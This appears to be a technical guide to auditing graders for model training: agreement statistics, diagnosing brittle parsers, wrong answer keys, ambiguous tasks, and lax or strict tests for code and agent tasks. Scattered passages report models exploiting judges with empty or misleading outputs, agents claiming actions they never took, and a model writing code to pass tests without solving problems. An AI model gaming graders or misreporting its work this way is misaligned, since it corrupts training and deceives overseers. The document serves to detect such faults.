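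Kappa can be negative even when raters usually agree. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of legal text extraction, two sets of ratings for the form of summaries matched exactly 78.6 percent of the time and never differed by more than a point, yet kappa was −0.11 because nearly all the ratings fell in one category. *AdversaBench* (2026) gives the usual labels for kappa, strong agreement above 0.8 and moderate agreement from 0.6 to 0.8, but warns that they mislead when one verdict dominates. A model's acceptance rate rises as it improves, so kappa can fall over a training run even if the graders are as accurate as before.

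Published comparisons of raw agreement and kappa need care too. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges against human preferences on the MT-Bench benchmark. The judge with the highest kappa had 84.9 percent raw agreement but a kappa of only 0.51. Chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because 84.9 percent agreement gives a kappa of about 0.70 when two labels are equally common. The raw figure excludes ties, which kappa apparently includes. Publishing the four counts behind a comparison avoids this problem, because readers can then compute any measure themselves.

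Neither measure identifies which tasks are flawed, and comparing how often the graders accept responses to a task isn't enough either. In the pencil task, where the key is 74 and the right answer is 84, suppose eight responses answer 74 and eight answer 84. A checker using the key accepts the first eight, and a solver that answers 84 accepts the other eight. The two graders have the same acceptance rate even though they disagree on all sixteen responses.

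### Combining verdicts into one score per task

A task's disagreement rate is the share of its responses on which the graders' verdicts are not all the same, ignoring missing verdicts. A response needs at least two verdicts to count. Suppose two models each give eight responses to the train task, and three graders judge all sixteen. The checker reads only the number, not the unit.

| Final answer | Responses | Checker | Judge with key | Independent solver |
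|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 minutes | 5 | accept | accept | accept |
| 1.5 hours | 6 | reject | accept | accept |
| 1 h 30 min | 1 | reject | no verdict | accept |
| 130 minutes | 4 | reject | reject | reject |

The graders disagree on 7 of the 16 responses, a disagreement rate of 0.44. This rate shows that the task deserves attention but not which grader disagrees with the others, so the rate for each pair should be stored with it. The checker and the judge disagree on 6 of the 15 responses they both graded (0.40), the checker and the solver on 7 of 16 (0.44), and the judge and the solver on none of 15.

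The rate can also exaggerate the number of separate problems. Six of the seven disputed responses contain the same answer, "1.5 hours", which a reviewer needs to settle only once. The number of distinct disputed answers, two here, is a better measure of the reviewer's work. The rate is more useful for judging how much a flaw affects training.

Vote entropy measures how evenly the graders split on a response. If *p* is the share of verdicts that accept it, then

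H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

with H = 0 when the graders are unanimous. A response of "1.5 hours" has two acceptances and one rejection, so its entropy is 0.92. "1 h 30 min" has one of each, which gives the maximum of 1, but only because the judge returned no verdict. Averaged over all sixteen responses, the task's vote entropy is (6 × 0.92 + 1) / 16, or 0.41. With only three graders, entropy adds little to the disagreement rate. It is more useful with a large panel, where a single dissenter should count for less than an even split.

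Entropy and the disagreement rate are both zero when every grader makes the same mistake, as when a solver also answers 74 in the pencil task. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, studied a panel of 17 judges on items from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The majority was wrong on 23 percent of all items and on 9.8 percent of the half with the lowest vote entropy. A low score is therefore a reason to look at other tasks first, but it does not show that a task is sound.

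### Repeated calls to one judge

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured how consistent model judges are when asked the same question repeatedly and how often different judges agree. Two older OpenAI models each chose the better of two responses on 29 tasks, 50 times per task. On average, 13.6 percent of a judge's verdicts differed from its most common verdict on that task. The two judges agreed on 76 percent of the tasks, with a kappa of 0.51. Yagubyan deliberately paired responses of similar quality, so verdicts on whether a math answer is correct would probably vary less.

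A judge can be consistent without being accurate. For example, a judge that accepts every response is perfectly consistent. In *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026), models scoring conversations agreed with themselves almost perfectly, with kappas of 0.89 to 0.97, but agreed less with human raters, with kappas of 0.56 to 0.75. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, concludes that replication "sharpens a biased estimate".

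Repeats still help show how much of a disagreement is random. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026) ran a set of rules and a model judge on 294 conversations with mental-health chatbots, and the two agreed on only 35.4 percent. The judge gave the same verdicts in all three repeats, so random variation could not explain the disagreement. The judge chose the most likely word at each step, which removes most randomness anyway. A consistency check should use the same settings as the real grading run.

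Changing how a task is presented to a judge can reveal more than repeating the same prompt. In Ba and colleagues' data, the judges agreed unanimously on one wrong verdict, which stood out because their confidence changed unusually sharply when the two answers were swapped. For a judge that grades single responses, rewording the instructions would be a comparable test.

If a judge grades the same response more than once, the table needs a column for the repeat number, and the judge's verdicts should be reduced to one majority verdict before computing agreement or entropy. Otherwise the judge gets extra votes. If the judge in the train example graded each "1.5 hours" response five times, the split would change from two against one to six against one and the vote entropy would fall from 0.92 to 0.59, even though no grader had been added.

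## Tracing a disagreement to its cause

Fixing a disputed task can mean changing the checker's code, if it misreads an answer, or correcting the answer key. Looking at which graders disagree, and over which answers, usually narrows the possible causes to one or two.

| Pattern of verdicts | Likely cause | What else can produce it | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The checker rejects and the judges accept, mostly for answers in certain formats | A brittle parser | A lenient judge, or a question that demands one particular form | Rewrite the key in the disputed format and see whether the checker accepts it |
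| Graders with the key reject an answer on which key-free judges and solvers agree | A wrong key | A mistake that many models make, or a second reading of the question | Settle the reading, then calculate the answer without a model |
| Answers fall into two or more groups that recur when the models try again, and each is defensible | An ambiguous statement | A key that lists only one of several valid answers | Ask for the readings and have a solver answer each one |
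| One judge alone accepts empty or odd responses | A faulty judge | A checker that missed an answer the response does contain | Give the judge responses that contain no answer |

### One task with four faults

Suppose a jar holds 3 red and 5 blue marbles. Mia draws one marble, keeps it and draws another. What is the probability that both are red? The answer is 3/8 × 2/7, or 3/28. Anyone who forgets that only seven marbles remain for the second draw gets 3/8 × 2/8, or 3/32.

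Two models give eight responses each, and three graders judge all sixteen. The table shows the verdicts under each fault. In the ambiguous version, the statement omits the fact that Mia keeps the first marble, and the solver answers the question ten times.

| Fault | Final answer | Responses | Checker | Judge with key | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brittle parser (key 3/28) | 3/28 | 9 | accept | accept | accept |
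| Brittle parser | 3 out of 28 | 5 | reject | accept | accept |
| Brittle parser | 3/32 | 2 | reject | reject | reject |
| Wrong key (3/32) | 3/28 | 14 | reject | reject | accept |
| Wrong key | 3/32 | 2 | accept | accept | reject |
| Ambiguous statement (key 3/28) | 3/28 | 10 | accept | accept | accept in 6 runs of 10 |
| Ambiguous statement | 9/64 | 6 | reject | reject | accept in 4 runs of 10 |
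| Faulty judge (key 3/28) | 3/28 | 15 | accept | accept | accept |
| Faulty judge | none | 1 | reject | accept | reject |

With the brittle parser, all five disputed responses have the same format. The checker takes the last number as the answer, so it reads "3 out of 28" as 28. It accepts the same answer written as a fraction, which suggests that the answer key is correct.

With the wrong key, the checker and the judge agree with each other on every response, and the solver contradicts them each time. The two responses that repeat the key's mistake are useful evidence because, without them, the checker and the judge would reject every response, as they also do when a task is too hard for the models.

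The ambiguous statement is harder to recognize. If Mia puts the first marble back, the probability is 3/8 × 3/8, or 9/64. If the solver runs once and answers 3/28, it agrees with the other graders on all sixteen responses, and the task looks sound. If it answers 9/64, it disagrees with them on all sixteen, and the key looks wrong. Running the solver several times can reveal the ambiguity. If it answers 9/64 in 40 percent of runs, five runs will include both answers with probability 1 − 0.6⁵ − 0.4⁵, or 91 percent.

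In the last version, the judge accepts a response that consists only of the words "Let's solve this step by step". This is one bad verdict in sixteen, but a model in training can learn to cause more of them. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run in which the judge had this weakness and 94 percent of the model's outputs became "Thought Process:".

An ambiguous task statement can look like a wrong answer key, so it is safer to test the statement before changing the key. The tests of the checker and the judge take little effort and can come first. A brittle parser or a weak judge causes the same kind of dispute on many tasks, so sorting disputed responses across tasks by answer format may explain many of them at once.

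### Testing the checker and the judge

Confirming a parser fault doesn't require judging a response. Xin rewrote answer keys in ways that preserve their meaning and recorded whether checkers still accepted them. If the key is 1/2 and the rewrite adds a period, the two are equal by construction, so a rejection must be a mistake. Accepting a rewrite that changes the value is also a mistake. Software engineers call this method metamorphic testing.

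The audit applied 43 kinds of rewrite to 4,990 keys and produced 307,420 verdicts. Xin invented 2,000 of the keys to cover forms rare in the datasets, such as sets and intervals. Two of the four checkers were configurations of Math-Verify. One expects LaTeX, the markup language models usually use for mathematics, and the other expects plain expressions. The cascade in the table tries a string match, then a numerical comparison, then a symbolic one.

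| Checker | Meaning-preserving rewrites accepted | Largest source of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 53.8% | Whitespace and punctuation (74.1% of failures) |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX (the default) | 79.9% | Whitespace and punctuation (93.0%) |
| Cascade | 87.3% | Unreduced fractions (52.0%) |
| String normalizer | 95.2% | Whitespace and punctuation (50.3%) |

The cascade never rejected a correct rewrite. Its only failures were crashes and inputs it could not parse, so it needs a different fix from the other three.

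Whitespace and punctuation rewrites made up about half of the test, which inflates their share of the failures. They are still the main problem for the default configuration of Math-Verify, which rejected 37 percent of them and less than 3 percent of everything else. Many of these failures came from a final period or line break. Stripping such characters before the comparison should fix most of the failures.

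The two Math-Verify configurations disagreed on 49.9 percent of pairs. Xin's counts imply that about half of these disagreements involved formats that the plain configuration is not meant to handle. On the formats that both are meant to handle, they disagreed on roughly a third of the pairs. This distinction matters for deciding whether the software has a bug, but the training rewards are wrong in either case.

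Xin also tested answers that were off by one. Three checkers rejected all of them, but the cascade rejected only the 1,081 where the answer key was below 10,000. It accepted all 206 where the key was 10,000 or more, because its rounding tolerance grows with the size of the answer. The cascade's average error rate of 16 percent does not show this threshold. In a cross-check, the cascade would accept responses that the other graders reject, but only on tasks with large answers.

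These percentages don't measure the share of real responses that a checker misgrades, because models produce some rewrites more often than others. The percentages also depend on the mix of keys. On keys from existing datasets alone, acceptance ranged from 57.5 to 88.3 percent, and the string normalizer was no longer ahead of the cascade.

The method is easy to apply to a single disputed task. In the marble example, one would rewrite the key as "3 out of 28" and run the checker, whose rejection would confirm the fault. If the checker accepts the rewrite, the problem may lie in extracting the answer from a longer response, so the next step is to place the key inside a full sentence. When Xin put "The answer is" before the key, three checkers accepted only 28 to 49 percent of the results. (The audit does not count these as defects, because some of the checkers expect another program to extract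 the answer first.)

The rewrite must also be a valid answer to the question. If the task requires a fraction in lowest terms, 6/56 is wrong even though it equals 3/28. A checker that accepts every rewrite may still be using a wrong answer key, because the test doesn't verify the key.

A similar test works for judges. The judge grades a blank response, a single colon, an opening phrase with no solution, and a response that stops halfway, all on tasks whose keys are known to be right. It should also grade long repetitive text, because Liu and colleagues found that general-purpose models often fail to notice repetition or truncation. If a judge accepts any of these, its verdicts should not count as evidence against a task.

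A judge can pass the test and still be fooled. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that searched judges' own likely outputs for misleading tokens. With these tokens added, judges accepted more than 90 percent of incorrect responses in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. These rates are an upper limit, and more realistic additions succeeded at most 58 percent of the time.

### Looking for a second reading

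A question can get different answers without being ambiguous. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) calls a question ambiguous only if its valid answers cannot all be true under one reading. "What is the capital of Georgia?" is ambiguous because Georgia can mean the country, whose capital is Tbilisi, or the US state, whose capital is Atlanta. "Where is the Colosseum?" is unambiguous because Rome, Italy and Europe are all correct.

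A practical test is to ask a model for every valid answer and check whether the answers conflict. This distinguishes an ambiguous task statement from an incomplete answer key, which can look the same in a verdict table. If a task asks for a number whose square is 49, both 7 and −7 are valid and they do not conflict, so a key that lists only one of them is incomplete. In the marble task, 3/28 and 9/64 cannot both be the probability of the same event, so the task statement needs a word or two to clarify which event is meant.

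The model may invent an answer, and an invented answer will conflict with the valid ones. Lee and colleagues deal with this by comparing up to ten answers in pairs. If only one answer is invented, all the conflicts involve that answer, whereas a real ambiguity produces conflicts between groups of answers. They trained a classifier to use these patterns and compared it with simpler methods on factual questions. One simpler method, counting distinct answers, labeled every question ambiguous. The classifier was much better at recognizing clear questions, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 86 out of 100, but it scored only 61 on ambiguous ones. Short math answers should be easier to compare, because a program can usually tell whether two numbers are equal.

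Another approach is to examine the possible readings of a question instead of the answers to it. In *From Answers to Interpretations*, Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) had a model list possible clarifications of a question, grouped those with the same meaning and measured how many distinct readings remained. They argue that answers can mislead because a solver that knows too little may give the same guess under every reading, which hides an ambiguity, or answer one reading inconsistently, which suggests an ambiguity that isn't there.

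Averaged over three datasets, asking only for a question's possible readings reached an AUC of 0.63, while methods that also answered each clarified question reached 0.61. Both are only slightly better than chance, so neither would be a good way to screen a whole dataset. But asking only for readings used 4 to 26 times fewer output tokens, and it may work better on tasks the graders already disagree on, where ambiguity is presumably more common.

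Ambiguity in a question affects grading only when it changes the answer. For example, asking for the tallest building in the world causes no problem if the same building is tallest whether one measures to the tip or to the highest occupied floor. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) counts a question as ambiguous only if its readings lead to different answers, and asks the model for up to five pairs of reading and answer. That format suits training tasks well. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) includes a prompt that could be adapted, which asks whether a question is ambiguous, why, and what the possible readings are.

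The most convincing test is to write a clarified statement for each reading and give each one to the solver several times. If "Mia keeps the first marble" always produces 3/28 and "Mia puts the first marble back" always produces 9/64, the original wording caused the split. If the answers to a clarified statement still vary, the solver is probably making mathematical errors, or a further ambiguity remains. *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (2026) takes a similar approach to vague financial questions, computing a separate reference answer for each reading so that a response can be compared with the answer for the reading it used.

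None of these tests reveals which reading the task's author intended, and neither will more verdicts from the same judge. *NL-PAC* (Anahtarci, 2026) proves a version of this claim. Suppose a judge labels comments as toxic or safe, its instructions don't mention sarcasm, and both labels fit the instructions on 10 percent of comments. Two possible intentions could differ on all of those comments, yet the judge's labels would be the same under either. Whichever label a learner trained on the judge's labels chooses for such a comment is wrong under one of the intentions, so its error rates under the two intentions add up to at least 10 percent. Under at least one intention, it is therefore wrong at least 5 percent of the time, however many labels it has.

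The ambiguity that Anahtarci measures depends on the model and the prompt. In an experiment with a small model, one prompt gave a lower bound on error that was above zero, while a paraphrase of that prompt gave a bound of zero, so it is worth asking for readings of a question with more than one prompt wording before concluding that the question is clear.

### When solvers agree against the key

Once the reading is settled, if solvers and key-free judges agree on an answer that differs from the key, their agreement is evidence against the key. The solvers deserve more weight, because judges tend to be less accurate without a key. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models as judges on 2,000 responses, half of them correct, with and without the key. All but the smallest model lost between 6 and 19 percentage points of accuracy without the key. Qwen3-32B fell from 95.8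 to 78.9 percent.

A solver may miss a correct key on a hard problem or match a wrong one. In *BIG-MATH*, Albalak, Phung and colleagues (2025) assembled over 250,000 math problems for reinforcement learning. For several sources, they kept a problem only if at least one sampled solution matched the key. They sampled 64 solutions from a small model and, for some problems, five to eight from a much larger one. They warn that a matching solution does not prove the key right, because the key may contain a common mistake or have appeared in the model's training data.

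The distribution of answers is more informative. If sixteen attempts produce twelve different answers, the problem is probably hard, but if fourteen of them produce 3/28, either the key is wrong or the models share a mistake. A calculation that does not rely on a model's reasoning can often show which. For the marble task, a short program can list all 56 ordered draws of two marbles and count the 6 in which both are red. For an equation, substituting both answers is enough. When no such check exists, someone should compare the key with the original source, where a copying error may be obvious.

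### How often a dispute means a flawed task

Two test sets for judges contain disputed responses that people later examined. In both, most of the disputed responses were simply incorrect.

To build VerifyBench-Hard, Yan and colleagues generated about 1.45 million responses with 18 models and had five strong judges grade them using the answer key. They selected 2,000 responses on which the judges split three to two, and at least two people labeled each one. Removing unsuitable cases left 1,000 responses, of which 709 were incorrect and 291 correct. These cases were hard for other judges too. GPT-4o was right on 72.6 percent of them, barely better than the 70.9 percent it would have scored by rejecting every response.

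Liu and colleagues had responses judged in two rounds and removed any that got a unanimous verdict in either round. The first round used three sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, plus Math-Verify for some of the math datasets. The second used DeepSeek-V3 with several prompts. After further filtering, about 5,000 disputed responses went to human annotators, who labeled most of them incorrect.

Gupta and Joshi read this result as a sign that judges accept too much. They may well be right, and Yan and colleagues report that larger models in particular tended to accept wrong answers. But inferring a lean towards acceptance from the proportions also requires knowing how many responses were incorrect before the selection. If 70 percent of all the responses had been incorrect, and the judges had erred equally often in both directions, about 70 percent of the three-to-two splits would have been incorrect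 too.

Some of the disputes came from flawed tasks. Liu and colleagues' annotators labeled some cases invalid, for example because the question was incomplete or because it had several parts and the answer key had a different number of answers. The final test set has 1,092 correct, 1,526 incorrect and 199 invalid responses (7.06 percent of the total).

That figure is not the rate of flawed tasks among disputes, because the invalid class also includes responses that were cut off, repeated themselves endlessly or refused to answer, and these problems don't make the task flawed. The figure is also lower because DeepSeek-V3 had already removed questions with incomplete keys. The researchers later removed some incorrect responses for balance, which raises it. VerifyBench-Hard has no comparable figure, because Yan and colleagues do not report how many of the cases they removed were flawed tasks.

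Disagreement among judges over a single response is therefore weak evidence that the task is flawed. Most likely, some judge accepted a wrong answer. Repeated disputes over the same answer to the same task would be stronger evidence, but VerifyBench-Hard cannot be used to measure how much stronger. Its 1,000 responses come from 945 questions, so it rarely includes more than one dispute about the same question.

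Neither study tests the wrong-key pattern, because judges that share a wrong key usually agree and the selection kept only disputed cases. To measure how often a disagreement between solvers and the key means the key is wrong, people need to work out the answers independently for a sample of such tasks.

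## Code and agent tasks

In many training tasks, a model must do work such as fixing a bug, setting up a server or booking a flight, rather than give an answer. An agent is a model that uses tools to do such work, and its response is the whole attempt, from the first command to the final message. These tasks usually have a test instead of an answer key. The test either runs the changed program on chosen inputs or examines the final state of files and databases. Most tasks also have a reference solution, which shows that the task can be done.

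When a task has an answer key, the checker only has to recognize different ways of writing the same answer. But a bug can have many correct fixes, so whoever writes the test has to choose which properties of the result to check. A test is too strict if it rejects valid solutions because they lack something the instruction never asked for. It can also be too lax and accept wrong solutions because it ignores something the instruction did ask for, and the same test can have both flaws.

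### What the test and the judge each see

The test checks only the outcome, while a model judge can read the instruction and the record of the agent's actions, including commands, screenshots and messages. *AgentLens* (2026), which describes a system for reviewing coding agents, notes that an agent can pass a test while skipping required checks or misreporting what it did, and that these failures are visible in the record.

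The judge has to receive that record and use it. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) inserted faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk. Four types of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged. A judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged 34 to 76 percent of these faulty runs, depending on the type. Its input was identical for the faulty and the correct runs, so it flagged correct runs just as often and was not detecting the faults. When instructed to check each step, the same model flagged all of these faults and none of 100 correct runs.

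Real records are longer and harder to follow. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared three judges with human labels on 200 coding runs. The judges did well on narrow points, such as whether the agent had left its environment intact, but struggled to decide whether it had followed the instruction, which requires tracking every action. People also find agent runs hard to judge. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), agreement between two annotators had a kappa of 0.53 to 0.57 on outcomes and 0.40 to 0.45 on whether the agent had worked properly.

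The record can also mislead a judge, because an agent can write that it canceled a booking without canceling it. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) therefore rely on the final state whenever it can settle the point. In one banking task, they removed the call that logged a customer's identity check from an otherwise correct run. The run passed a grader that accepted the conversation as proof of the check but failed one that required the database entry.

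### The four combinations of verdicts

| Test | Judge | What it suggests | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass | accept | The attempt is probably correct, unless both missed the same requirement | Read a random sample carefully |
| pass | reject | The test is too lax, or the judge wants something the instruction doesn't ask for | Write a test for the disputed requirement and run it on the attempt and the reference solution |
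| fail | accept | The test is too strict, the environment is broken, or the judge believed a false report | Find the check that failed and look for its basis in the instruction |
| fail | reject | The agent probably failed, but a broken task can also make it fail | Run the reference solution in the same environment |

### When the test passes and the judge objects

*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,487 attempts that had passed the tests of five coding benchmarks. For each attempt, a model listed what the instruction required and wrote new tests for anything the code seemed to get wrong. A new test counted only if the reference solution passed it and the attempt failed it. Another model then discarded tests that went beyond the instruction. Of the attempts, 1,545 (34.4 percent) failed at least one of the remaining tests. On the three largest benchmarks, the rate ranged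 from 7.6 percent for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug fixes, to 43.5 percent for DeepSWE, which has hand-written tests.

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, also checked passing attempts on DeepSWE and found only 12 wrong ones among 1,344 (0.9 percent). Most of the gap between the studies seems to come from what each counts as wrong. Rajan ran each attempt and the reference solution on the same inputs, and 542 attempts (40 percent) differed from the reference on something the instruction specifies. Two model reviewers both called 47 of these wrong. A stricter model review confirmed 12 of the 47, judged 20 harmless and left 15 undecided. Rajan calls the result a lower bound. The studies also used different attempts, and Rajan left out tasks with known faults, so the figures are not directly comparable.

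A difference from the reference solution can also point to a fault in the task. Rajan examined 873 passing attempts from the data used to train an open coding model, and 169 differed from the reference on a case the task describes. A model reviewer classified 60 of these attempts as wrong and 91 as harmless. Of the 91 harmless attempts, 15 followed the written task more closely than the reference did.

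Unclear instructions make these disputes harder to settle. To save work, Yao, Wang and colleagues tried reusing the tests written for one attempt on every other attempt at the same task. The reused tests rejected 1,863 attempts on three benchmarks, but the full audit had rejected only 49.2 percent of those. The researchers attribute the mismatch mainly to requirements that the instructions only implied.

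### When the test fails the attempt

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) re-examined 150 attempts that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. The agents in these benchmarks operate web browsers or desktop software. Two models from different companies labeled every attempt from its full record, including screenshots. Two groups of people then labeled 104 of the attempts without seeing the models' labels. These included all 74 on which the models disagreed about the verdict or the cause of the failure.

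| Benchmark | Attempts | Genuine failure | Grader error | Broken task | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop software) | 57 | 47 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena (websites) | 23 | 18 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena (websites with images) | 23 | 18 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena (business software) | 24 | 23 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench (open web) | 23 | 16 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| All | 150 | 122 | 16 | 7 | 5 |

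Most of the failures were genuine, but 23 (15.3 percent) came from the grader or the task. WebArena's checker rejected acceptable answers, while some AssistantBench tasks sent agents to search engines that no longer worked. A judge that checks only whether the agent finished would fail the agent on those broken tasks, as the test does, so comparing their verdicts would not reveal the problem.

The 15.3 percent figure is uncertain because annotators disagreed. On the 104 attempts that everyone labeled, individual annotators considered between 7.7 and 20.2 percent of the recorded failures wrong. Both models found fewer grader errors without screenshots. One found 8 instead of 14, and the other found 6 instead of 10.

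The audit included only recorded failures, so it could not find tests that were too lax. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) found that WorkArena could accept runs with side effects, although the table shows no flaws in it. Abrich added an unrequested change to correct runs, and in the main experiment WorkArena's form checker passed all 36 altered runs. The checker confirmed that the requested change had happened but did not reliably confirm that everything else had stayed the same.

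Strict tests can make a task look much harder than it is. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports defects in 28 of the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, even though the benchmark's creators had reviewed them extensively before release. In 57 percent of the defective tasks, the test and the instruction disagreed. Other tasks had broken when outside software or websites changed, or had too little memory or time. After the repairs, the pass rate on five tasks rose from at most 15 percent to over 50 percent, mostly because the tests now accepted valid solutions.

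### Judges that predict what a test will do

Rajan's audit also compared a judge with test results. A model wrote code changes for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, trying to pass the tests without solving the problem. On 11 tasks (22.4 percent), it found a change that passed but behaved differently from the reference solution. A stronger model did so on 57.8 percent, so the rate depends on the model as well as on the tests.

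To repair the lax tests, a model then wrote new tests meant to reject the wrong changes, and Rajan ran each one on the reference solution. Of the 105 that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9 percent) rejected the reference solution and were therefore defective. The defective tests Rajan examined had ordinary bugs, such as a wrong import path or a check that contradicted the program's documented behavior.

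A model judge also predicted whether each new test would block its target, meaning that the reference solution would pass and the wrong change would fail. Across four versions of the procedure, the judge said "blocks" 92 times, and running the code settled 61 of those cases:

- In 31 cases, the judge was right.
- In 14 cases, the test rejected the reference solution.
- In 16 cases, the test accepted both the reference solution and the wrong change.

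The judge agreed with the actual results at a kappa of 0.41 over 168 pairs, each consisting of a test and a wrong change. This figure covers only tests that the reference solution passed, so it excludes the 14 cases in which the judge endorsed a test that rejected correct code.

In one version, the judge marked 7 of 8 tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only 1. The audit's first release, in June 2026, relied on the judge and reported 9 of 11 tasks repaired. A later release added test runs and corrected the claim.

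These results come from few tasks and one family of models. They also measure how well a judge predicts the result of running code, not how well it judges whether an agent followed an instruction. Still, there is little reason to ask a judge for a prediction when the test can be run. Model-written tests are useful after running the test. In a later round, Rajan obtained working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes.

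### Testing the grader itself

Some agent tasks use a model judge as their official grader. MCP-Atlas, a benchmark for using software tools, uses one judge for all its tasks. The judge compares the agent's answer with a list of factual claims. Zhang and colleagues gave this judge the same input twice, at the setting that removes most randomness, and its verdict changed on 72 of 500 tasks (14.4 percent). It also rejected a correct paraphrase of the reference answer on 47 tasks. Its instructions allow numbers to be off by up to 5 percent, but it rejected numbers 4 percent off on 100 tasks and accepted numbers 6 percent off on 40.

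Repeating the judge's call before investigating a disagreement would expose many of the unstable verdicts, but not necessarily the paraphrase errors.

Zhang and colleagues also ran benchmark tests on solutions whose correctness they could establish. The reference solution and a harmless variation should pass, while a solution missing a necessary step should fail, as should normally doing nothing. Some tests rejected correct solutions, but most of the errors they found were tests accepting incorrect ones. On 36 of 106 DeepSWE tasks, the reference solution still got full marks with one block of changes removed.

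Model-written tests tended to be too strict. Even the tests from Zhang and colleagues' own system accepted only 45 percent of the reference solutions for 33 Terminal-Bench tasks. If a model-written test rejects an attempt that the official test accepts, either test could easily be wrong.

### How far to trust a defect label

A judge can also look for defects by reading the task alone, without seeing any attempts to solve it. Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, used GPT-5.4 to screen a large pool of command-line training tasks. The model read each task's instruction, test and environment setup, then labeled the task either "clean" or with one of seven kinds of defect. It labeled 35.8 percent of the tasks clean and 40.4 percent as having a test that was too weak.

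To check GPT-5.4's labels, the researchers drew 15 tasks from each of the eight categories, 120 in total, and had Claude Opus 4.8 judge them without seeing those labels.

| GPT-5.4's label | Claude: clean | Claude: defective | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| Defective | 11 | 94 | 105 |

Claude confirmed 94 of the 105 defects (89.5 percent), but it called 103 of the 120 tasks defective, so much of that agreement would have occurred by chance. The models agreed on 100 of the 120 tasks, which gives a kappa of only about 0.28 for this sample. A "defective" label is good evidence that another model will flag the task too. It doesn't prove that the task is defective, because nobody ran the tasks for this comparison and both models may flag the same harmless thing.

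A "clean" label is much less reliable. Claude confirmed only 6 of 15 such labels, and with so few tasks the true confirmation rate could plausibly be from 20 to 64 percent. If it is 40 percent, both models would call only about 14 percent of the whole pool clean. It is safer to read "clean" as "this model found no defect".

The detailed categories were the least reliable, as the models agreed on the category for only 22.5 percent of the tasks. Chance agreement would be 12.5 percent, because the sample had equal numbers of tasks from the eight categories. The researchers note that a task can have several defects, so two models may emphasize different ones and both be right. The category is therefore a poor basis for choosing a repair unless someone reproduces the defect first.

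Categories can be assigned more consistently. Buchanan and colleagues used only four, each tied to a likely type of repair, and two coding agents agreed on the main category with a kappa of 0.80 over 89 tasks. Despite this agreement, many flags did not match the repairs that the maintainers finally released. The procedure flagged 35 tasks, of which 20 were among the 28 repaired, giving a precision of 57.1 percent and a recall of 71.4 percent. These figures may be too high, because the procedure had helped to choose the repairs.

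### A hidden formatting requirement

In *ProbeAgent*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) generated tasks automatically and had a model review the ones that passed basic execution checks. In 255 of 1,451 rounds, the reviewer reported that the test imposed a requirement missing from the instruction. Buchanan and colleagues describe a similar case, in which the test required a database file to remain identical byte for byte but the instruction never said so.

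Here is a simpler invented case. An instruction tells the agent to read a list of sales and write each region's total to a file called totals.csv. The correct totals are 310.5 and 82. The test compares the file character by character with a stored copy that contains 310.50 and 82.00. Two models make eight attempts each:

| Result | Attempts | Test | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 310.50 and 82.00 | 5 | pass | accept |
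| 310.5 and 82 | 8 | fail | accept |
| A wrong total | 2 | fail | reject |
| No file, but the agent reports saving one | 1 | fail | accept |

The test and the judge disagree on nine attempts. In one of them, checking the final state shows that the file does not exist, so the judge was wrong to accept the agent's account. The other eight all have the same format, which suggests a single cause.

Running the reference solution shows that the environment works, but it doesn't reveal the flaw, because the stored copy came from that solution. It is more useful to take a file that passed and remove only the unnecessary zeros. If the file now fails, the format caused the failure. The reviewer then checks the instruction for a rule about decimal places and finds none.

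This matters for training even though some attempts pass. The model in training might make eight attempts, of which only one uses two decimal places and six have the right totals in the other format. Training would then reward the decimal places and penalize six correct calculations, much as the wrong key did in the pencil task.

Reviewers could reasonably call the test too strict or the instruction incomplete, and each description suggests a different repair. If they change the test to compare numbers, they can check the repair by running the new test on the saved attempts. The 13 correct files should pass, and the other three attempts should still fail. If they change the instruction to require two decimal places, they need new attempts to check the repair, because the agents that made the old ones never saw that requirement.

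## Comparing the answer key with the models' majority answer

The majority answer to a task is the final answer that appears most often among the sampled responses, even if fewer than half of them give it. It can help reviewers find errors in an answer key. If most responses give 84 and the key lists 74, a reviewer should check the task. Some training methods use the majority answer as the key, either because the task has no key or because the existing one looks wrong. This is riskier than flagging the task for review, because if the majority answer is wrong, training rewards wrong answers, whereas an unnecessary review only wastes a few minutes of a reviewer's time.

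For both uses, equivalent answers have to be counted as one. In the train task, twelve of the sixteen responses gave the right duration, but in three forms. A program that counts strings would choose "1.5 hours", with six votes, and a strict checker would then report that the majority answer doesn't match the key, "90 minutes". If the program groups equivalent answers first, all twelve votes match the key.

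### Four published rules

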